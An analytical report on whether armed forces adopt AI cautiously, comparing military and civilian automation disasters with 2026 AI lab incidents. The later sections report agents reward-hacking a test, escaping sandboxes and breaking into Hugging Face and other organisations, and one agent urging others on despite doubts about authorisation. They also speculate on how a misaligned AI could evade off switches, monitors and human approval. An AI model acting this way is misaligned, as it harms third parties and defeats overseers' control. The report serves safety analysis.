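The second is the "30-day rule", which many accounts overstate. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries from suppliers so that it *can* deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. He did not order units to use every model after 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry write that Trump's June order also set a one-month mandate, but the order's public text only calls for making frontier models available "without delay". Hegseth's rule still puts pressure on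 testers, because a supplier that needs three months for military safety checks will look worse than one that needs three weeks.

Kane and Chaudhry also complain that the June order names no office responsible for assuring that AI is safe and provides no money for the work. The first complaint is only partly right, because the order gives the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But it doesn't say who must apply those methods to each new model before troops receive it, which is the more expensive job.

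The pressure continued through the autumn. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should be ready to begin work by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the team planning the command has promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Combat is a realistic test, but a flaw discovered there could turn a weapon on the wrong people.

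Some new rules still favour caution. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Parts of the Pentagon are still careful, but their current leaders regard a delay as a failure.

### Ukraine, Israel and China

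Ukraine's forces adopt quickly because they have to. Senior commanders at first resisted small drones with live video, and later drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which looked too primitive, but they gave way to demand from the front. Ukraine also tests new versions of its drones in battle. The company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300 per drone, and Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

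Yet all of these systems still need at least one human pilot, mainly because the technology isn't good enough to replace one. Each drone also carries a small warhead and soon runs out of power, so a failure usually kills a few people at most. Ukraine shows that an army can adopt AI fast without risking a large loss of control, but the limited reach of each machine protects it more than formal caution does.

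Israel was quick to use Lavender in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that the army approved wide use of the system after staff checked several hundred targets by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It also reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. If the sample was representative, up to about 3,700 of them were marked in error. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

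If the report is accurate, the army did test the system but then accepted too high an error rate. A formal test measures how often a system fails, but commanders decide how much failure to accept, and they may accept a great deal when their country feels under threat.

Much less is known about China. Steckler cites a report that Chinese soldiers train to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, which suggests that their commanders know how AI can fail. Plumb and Horowitz say that Chinese adoption is accelerating but give no figures. There is no public record of test results or failed systems that would show whether Chinese forces are cautious or just don't disclose their failures.

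### When the claim holds

The claim that armed forces adopt AI cautiously is most convincing for a complete weapon that a service buys in peacetime, that people outside the buying organisation test, and whose software rarely changes. A ship's missile-defence gun roughly fits this description. The claim is less convincing for a commercial language model inside targeting software, which changes often, probably needs no senior review under Directive 3000.09, and comes from a supplier that competes partly on speed of delivery.

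Much of the protection also depends on who is in charge. Congress would have to change the law to abolish operational testing of major weapons, but Hegseth needed only a memo to halve the office that supervises that testing. A service may still choose to be careful, and many officers will want to be, because their own troops are near the weapons.

War weakens these safeguards further. Steckler expects a total war against a country such as China to remove most of the eight barriers, including much of the time reviews now take, but to leave some technical and industrial limits. That would help the United States field what it needs, and he sees it partly as a reason to prepare earlier. But armed forces would then be least cautious in a great-power war, when a control failure could do the most damage.

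## Have automated systems failed worse in military or civilian hands?

Armed forces and private companies have both run automated systems for decades, and official inquiries have examined the worst failures in detail. Comparing their records is one way to check whether military organisations handle dangerous technology more carefully than civilian ones. Almost none of these systems used modern AI, so the records are mostly evidence about malfunction.

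### Are accidents inevitable?

The Yale sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see, so small faults can combine in ways that confuse the operators. In a tightly coupled system, one failure reaches the next part before anyone can work out what is happening and step in. Perrow thought a nuclear power station was both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually notice a mistake in one department before it does much harm elsewhere.

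Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied air traffic control, nuclear power stations and US aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. Carrier crews land jets on a short moving runway at night and replace many of their sailors every year, yet rarely have a major accident. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features that this school credits for the good record, including backup channels for communication and decisions, constant training, learning from near misses, and giving authority to the people closest to the danger. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

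The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives. He found a long history of close calls, although the United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which had seemed to favour the high-reliability school. In a summary of his research, also called *Limits of safety*, he blames complexity, tight coupling and the self-interest of people inside the organisations, which limits what they learn from accidents. He also says that extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several things to fail together.

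His example of that last problem is a 1968 accident at Thule, a US base in Greenland. The base had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles, and the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby so that its crew could report whether the radar was still there if commanders lost contact with it. One of these bombers, carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at once, just as they might in a real attack.

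Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better, although there had been no accidental nuclear explosion. That record is hard to interpret because n years without an accident show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly chance of one is below about 3/n. By the same arithmetic, it takes about 3,000 weapons tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. About 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion therefore show, at that level of confidence, only that the risk is below about 1 in 27 per year. The true risk could be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

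Both theories are also hard to refute. Believers in high reliability can explain a disaster at a careful organisation by saying that it wasn't careful enough, and Perrow's followers can explain the absence of one by saying that the organisation has been lucky so far. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems, and propose studying the safety of the whole system instead. One reason is that reliability and safety are different, so a machine can kill people even when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

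### Missiles fired at the wrong aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode, it can fire without human action unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were much too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query, also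 had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew saw little of the wider air picture.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found no negligence by the crew. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

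The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. That approach would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would be wrong. The board also noted that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

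In some of the 2003 Patriot incidents, a person had to approve the shot. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

The Navy's Aegis system can do much the same things as the Patriot, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the Navy organised its crews to rely more on human judgment. A worse accident still happened on 3 July 1988. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner that had taken off from a nearby airport, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending towards them.

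Iraq had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, so the crew were expecting one. Kahn and colleagues also quote a 1991 Navy training manual, written three years after the disaster, which told crews they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct IFF response. A person who follows that rule can make the same mistake as a Patriot computer.

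The deadliest case of the 2020s so far happened near Tehran's main airport on 8 January 2020. Iran had just fired missiles at US positions in Iraq and expected retaliation, but it left its airspace open. An operator in a Revolutionary Guard missile unit fired at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after takeoff, killing 176 people.

Canadian investigators, in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), thought the missile unit's direction system was probably misaligned by 105 degrees, so an airliner leaving the airport would have appeared to come from the direction of Iraq. According to Iran's report, as WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) describes it, the operator told his command about the object, got no reply and fired without permission. The Canadians had no evidence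 against this account but rejected Iran's attempt to put most of the blame on the operator. They blamed senior officials for placing missile units on high alert beside a working airport without closing the airspace or warning airlines.

Outsiders still don't know why the operator fired at this flight. FlightGlobal points out that four others left the airport after the unit had moved to the position where Iran says the error began.

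### An airliner, a power grid and a stock market

The civilian disaster most like these cases involved the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with new software called MCAS. The software could push the nose down to prevent a stall, but it relied on a single sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. A similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

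Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals and assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. Kahn and colleagues cite US accident investigators, who found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The software worked as specified, so this is a clear example of a reliable part in an unsafe system.

Warnings also came before both crashes. The day before the first, the same aircraft had the same problem, and its crew landed safely with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. After the first crash, analysts at the US aviation regulator estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The regulator told pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

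The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. According to the joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 14:14, with no indication on the screens. Over the next hour and a half, three major power lines sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. The operators didn't notice, even when neighbouring utilities phoned to report problems. Computer staff knew that some of the machines had failed, but they didn't tell the operators that the alarms were gone.

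At 16:05 another important line failed, and the blackout then spread faster than anyone could react. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down. The task force thought the operators could have prevented this by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area beforehand. A later study estimated that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, many more than officials had counted at the time.

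The flash crash of 6 May 2010 happened much faster but killed nobody. US regulators reported that a trading firm had started an automated programme at 14:32 to sell about $4.1 billion of share-index futures. The programme set its pace by the market's trading volume, ignoring price and time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the programme sell faster.

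The Dow Jones index was soon down nearly 1,000 points on the day. At 14:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then mostly recovered within about 20 minutes, and exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades. Some people put more blame on other causes than the regulators did, and US prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing fake orders that contributed to the crash. The pause is the most useful part of the story because its designers had prepared a way to interrupt the system before they knew which program would cause trouble.

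### Are accident rates more informative?

The three military disasters killed 469 people and the civilian ones about 440. These totals mean little, because choosing other famous accidents would change both.

Aviation has better data. The US armed forces count an accident as a "Class A mishap" if it kills or permanently disables someone, destroys an aircraft or does about $2.5 million of damage. The Army reported about 1.9 such accidents in flight per 100,000 hours in the 2024 fiscal year. The rate across the armed forces had risen by 55 per cent since 2020, according to Pentagon figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren released in December 2025. Scheduled US airlines usually have between 0.1 and 0.2 accidents per 100,000 hours, including those in which turbulence breaks a passenger's bones. The Army's rate is roughly ten times as high.

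But airlines and the military do very different kinds of flying. Airliners cruise at high altitude between long runways, while Army helicopters may fly low, at night and in formation. US private flying is also civilian, and it has about five accidents per 100,000 hours, around one of them fatal. The military accident rate falls between those of airlines and private pilots, so it would be a mistake to blame the gap on one operator being a military.

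Military and civilian accident definitions also differ. Military engines are so expensive that damage from a single bird can count as a Class A mishap. None of these rates separate accidents caused by automation from those caused by weather, worn parts or tired crews. The January 2025 collision over Washington between an Army helicopter and a regional airliner, which killed 67 people, belongs to both sectors.

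Nuclear reactors are a better comparison because the military and civilian technologies are more similar. The US Navy reports more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. Civilian power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, with three accidents that melted reactor cores, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

| | US Navy | Civil nuclear power worldwide |
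|---|---|---|
| Reactor-years (approximate) | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| Core-melt accidents | 0 | 3 |
| Average rate | None observed | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |
| 95% upper bound | 1 in 2,300 reactor-years | 1 in 2,600 reactor-years |

The Navy's upper bound comes from the same rule, 3/7,000. With three accidents, the numerator is about 7.75 instead of 3, which gives the civil bound. The Navy's record is excellent, but its true accident rate could still be as high as that of civil power. If Navy reactors were as risky as the civil average, we would expect about one accident in 7,000 reactor-years, with a 35 per cent chance of none. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately reduces that chance to about 17 per cent. The Navy is probably safer than the worldwide average, but the numbers alone don't prove it. Its reactors are also smaller than those in power stations and usually run well below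 full power.

Other military reactors have much worse safety records. In 1961 an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The same year, a reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight sailors died of radiation within weeks. In 1985 an accident while refuelling another Soviet submarine killed ten people. The differences among military reactors are at least as striking as the difference between the US Navy's reactors and civil ones.

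Secrecy makes these comparisons harder. The Soviet government hid its submarine accidents for years, and the full Defense Science Board report on the Patriot is classified. According to a Washington Post article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. Civilian companies hide mistakes too, but outside investigators usually examine airliner crashes and publish what they find.

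For many automated systems, there is also no count of total uses to compare the failures against. The Patriot is unusual because its figures are public, but even then the rate depends on what one counts. Breaking Defense reports that two of the Patriot's 11 launches in 2003 hit allied aircraft, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's friendly-fire rate of 18 per cent of engagements. Per sortie, the rate is only about 1 in 20,500. The rate per sortie is more relevant to a pilot judging how dangerous it is to fly, and the rate per engagement to a commander judging whether to trust a decision to fire. There is no comparable public count of how often Aegis crews have correctly identified aircraft in combat.

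### Coupling, feedback and the sector

The military and civilian disasters have more in common than the accident rates suggest. In each case, people lacked either the time to correct an error or a clear sign that there was one.

| Disaster | Time people had | Main obstacle to correcting the error | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the Tornado | Faulty IFF and a battery cut off from the wider air picture | 3 |
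| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes after take-off | The crew misread correct data | 290 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Under 3 minutes after take-off | A misaligned unit and no reply from command | 176 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Minutes in flight, but months between crashes | Pilots knew too little and the fix came too late | 346 |
| Blackout, 2003 | Nearly 2 hours | The alarms failed without anyone in the control room knowing | About 90 in New York City |
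| Flash crash, 2010 | About 13 minutes | Computers traded faster than people could follow | 0 |

The Ohio operators had far longer to act than a Patriot crew, but the extra time didn't prevent a disaster because, without alarms, they didn't know they needed to act. The flash crash shows that people can also deliberately loosen a tightly coupled system by adding an automatic pause. The crash caused little lasting harm partly because trades, unlike missile strikes, could be canceled afterward.

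The Army and the aviation regulator both had warnings but were too slow to act on them. The Army had seen the IFF system fail in exercises, and the regulator had its own estimate of future MAX crashes. This fits Sagan's argument that people's interests limit what organisations learn, which is as true of companies and regulators as of armies.

A recent carrier deployment also shows that high reliability can decline. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was protecting, the Harry S. Truman, and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation. The IFF system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The Gettysburg's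 crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of an engagement, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes.

This was one of four mishaps in a single deployment, including a collision with a merchant ship, according to the U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Carriers were the Berkeley researchers' best example, but this group had lost some of the conditions the theory relies on, such as training together and fixing known faults. The Navy responded by spending $55 million on correcting faults in Aegis, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). That could be the kind of learning the theory predicts, if the Navy also fixes the training.

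The record therefore supports ranking systems by their coupling and feedback more than by their sector. Sector still matters because war tends to combine tight coupling with poor feedback, which is a good reason to worry about weapons in particular. Airlines make thousands of flights a day and learn from small problems before they become large ones. A missile crew may not see a real attack until the first night of a war, and then has about a minute to respond.

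Even this conclusion is tentative. Six disasters, chosen partly because their causes are well known, can't establish what predicts disaster. Investigators also find tight coupling more easily after an accident than before it. A proper test would rate many systems, including ones that never made the news, on coupling and feedback in advance and then count their failures.

### Machines with aims of their own

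None of the machines in these accidents had aims that its designers didn't intend. MCAS kept working against its pilots because it was responding to a false reading. Pilots could turn it off with a pair of switches, and the switches worked. The Ethiopian crew used them, but couldn't move the tail by hand at high speed and turned the power back on. A misaligned AI system might try to disable its off switches, or behave well for as long as it expected anyone to use them.

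That makes clean records less informative. The 3/n rule assumes that the next year will be like the previous ones. This works reasonably well for a reactor, because its pipes don't behave differently when inspectors are present. A system that behaves well only while it is weak or closely watched could go any number of years without an accident, and those years would put no useful limit on what it might do later. Its accidents would also be harder to investigate. Engineers who replay a flight recorder can trust that the software isn't trying to mislead them, but they couldn't assume that about such a system.

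Some lessons do carry over, especially about human approval. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, compares military AI with a medical machine that gave patients repeated overdoses. The machine stopped so often for trivial errors that its operators got used to pressing a key to continue, and they pressed it even when the errors were real. A misaligned system could exploit the same habit by asking for approval so often that people stopped reading the requests. The blackout is a warning too, because an AI system could hide a problem from a control room by deliberately causing the kind of failure that a software bug caused in Ohio.

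History is therefore better evidence about AI in weapons, where one malfunction can kill hundreds, than about an AI system that escapes its developers. Slowing a process down usually helps with a malfunction, but it could give a misaligned system more time to prepare. The closest real cases to an escape are the 2026 incidents with AI agents at civilian companies, which are too few and too recent to estimate a rate from.

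## Do dangerous capabilities appear first in civilian AI labs?

Most of the AI agents that broke out of their limits in 2026 did so during tests run by or for the companies that built them. People who consider frontier labs the most dangerous setting think this was no coincidence, because labs train the strongest models, use them internally before anyone else can, and increasingly rely on them to build their successors. They argue that if people ever lose control of a highly capable AI system, it will probably happen inside a lab, with the world's most capable system, before outsiders have examined it.

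### Companies have the lead

Companies appear to be ahead of governments in AI computing power. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such computing, compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 80 per cent of their combined performance, up from 40 per cent in 2019, while governments and universities owned less than 20 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of such computing worldwide and could have missed secret government machines, but the shift towards company ownership was clear.

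The strongest models come from companies too. Stanford HAI (2026) describes a ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 its top tier consisted of Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The first led the fourth by only 22 points, so voters would prefer its answer to the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So a dangerous capability that appears first in one lab will probably appear in several others within a year.

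Governments sometimes get a dangerous capability first. WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread with a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had secretly developed and hackers had published. Armed forces may also have specialised AI, for example to track submarines, that no company would build. The claim that dangerous capabilities appear first in civilian labs is much stronger for general-purpose models, which worry safety researchers most.

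### The first critical model

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

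Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected web browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. OpenAI had released its first model rated "High", the level below Astra's, only seven months earlier.

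This is OpenAI's judgment of its own model. The company had some reason not to exaggerate, because the finding delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers.

The public uses Astra with its strongest hacking abilities blocked, but testers inside AI labs often have to switch off safeguards to learn everything a model can do. The least restricted version therefore exists inside the company, often months before release. OpenAI accepts that a misaligned model could do serious harm during internal development as well as after release.

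The problem also affects models that can work on one goal for a very long time. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction. A newer model, used internally, often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (an isolated computer that limits what a model can affect).

### AI that helps build its successor

AI already does much of the routine work at the labs. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). But the company says senior staff decide which problems are worth working on, which is much harder than completing a task someone else has specified.

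In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate depends on how well they judge work done by similar models.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

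The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. The tests favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

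Employees' estimates are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR had found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because its survey had too few participants and imprecise questions. Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

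That possibility matters for loss of control because a misaligned model that helps write training software, grade other models' answers or look for misbehaviour could pass its flaws to its successor, even if people still set the priorities. Faster progress also makes outside checks less useful. If an evaluator takes three months to study a model, developers will have made three months of progress by the end at the old pace, or the equivalent of six months at the old pace if progress doubles in speed.

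### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented control failure at a lab began when OpenAI tested how well its agents could hack. It gave them puzzles on computers with no internet access and didn't intend agents on different puzzles to communicate. The agents could still get software from an internal server. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

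OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how the limits failed. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the software server asking others for a missing file. More agents began leaving notes there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and the improvised message board, but OpenAI says the responders on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents then overloaded the server, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, closed the holes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way onto the internet the next day.

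From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find answers to the puzzles. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that they had already been cancelled.

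The attack did limited harm. The agents ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw some internal data. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, well after the attack, according to their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

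The agents were trying to cheat on a test, a behaviour that researchers call reward hacking. The 898 puzzles included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the puzzles that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answers, but they believed they would get credit only for finding them in the intended way, so they kept attacking for days. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check how they found the answers, and the attack earned them nothing.

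Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason, but another agent posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline.

Under Apollo Research's scheme, this was probably a deviation, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what was happening and nothing it disclosed suggests damage close to the $1.4 billion boundary. But "easily contained" doesn't fit well, since the episode lasted almost ten weeks from the first note and resumed within a day of the repair. As in the 2003 blackout, people had time to act but didn't understand what they were seeing.

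### Other agents outside their limits

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three unnamed organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this and several other incidents. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities, but Google revealed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Meta's Muse reached the internet and attacked another company because of a configuration error during a test by an outside firm.

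OpenAI also found that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. Agents collecting data from the Department of Education found access keys but obtained only public information. Others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that the research lab Transluce saw agents try and fail to hack an education department site. Transluce thought the agents were OpenAI's, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

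| Incident | What should have limited the agents | How the company found out | When it became public | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Isolated computers without internet access | A security alert six days after the break-in ended | July, the same month | Access to 41 servers and some private code and data |
| Claude at three organisations | Test environments that were set up incorrectly | A review of 141,000 test runs | July, for activity going back to April | Malicious software ran on 15 systems |
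| OpenAI agents on US government sites | Their instructions | A review of past activity | September, for activity during the summer | Some public information reposted |

The April date and the count of 15 systems come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). All three incidents are deviations, and the government one is the mildest. The delays are more worrying than the damage, since a system that can act unnoticed for months could do much more harm with a more harmful aim.

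The number of tests matters too, because even a small chance of failure per run can lead to many break-ins. If each of the three break-ins by Claude involved a single test run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000. A lab that performed ten times as many runs under the same conditions would expect 30 break-ins. Labs could prevent many of these by configuring tests correctly, so the rate doesn't measure how often a well-contained model would escape.

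### Can a company stop in time?

The strongest practical argument against ranking labs as the highest-stakes setting is that a company owns the computers its AI runs on. An army can't recall a missile, but a lab can stop a training run, cut off access to a model and repair its security before continuing, and the labs did all of this in 2026.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the growing risks of developing and testing models internally as one reason. OpenAI held back its largest run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training after its own agents took unauthorised actions.

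OpenAI again paused training and internal use after 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

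Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November. The company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if safety work fell short. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. This addresses internal deployment, since the company would otherwise rely on the model for research when the model was newest. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days.

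These pauses show that companies can stop, and will do so even at some disadvantage to themselves. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI believes its September pause hurt it competitively. But outsiders can't easily verify the pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic alone knows when pretraining was due to start and alone decides when its safety work is good enough.

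A company's off switch also helps only if its staff notice a problem and the switch works. In June, OpenAI's responders noticed a problem but let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several other signals that the company missed or failed to act on. In September, the kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), although OpenAI contained the model.

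METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this. The article also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

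A lab can probably stop a system that its staff are watching, as long as the system isn't trying to hide. This is good evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but weaker evidence about a misaligned model that understands how its developers monitor it.

### Small harm and no weapons

Sceptics can also point out that nobody died in any of these incidents, whereas malfunctioning military systems have killed hundreds of people.

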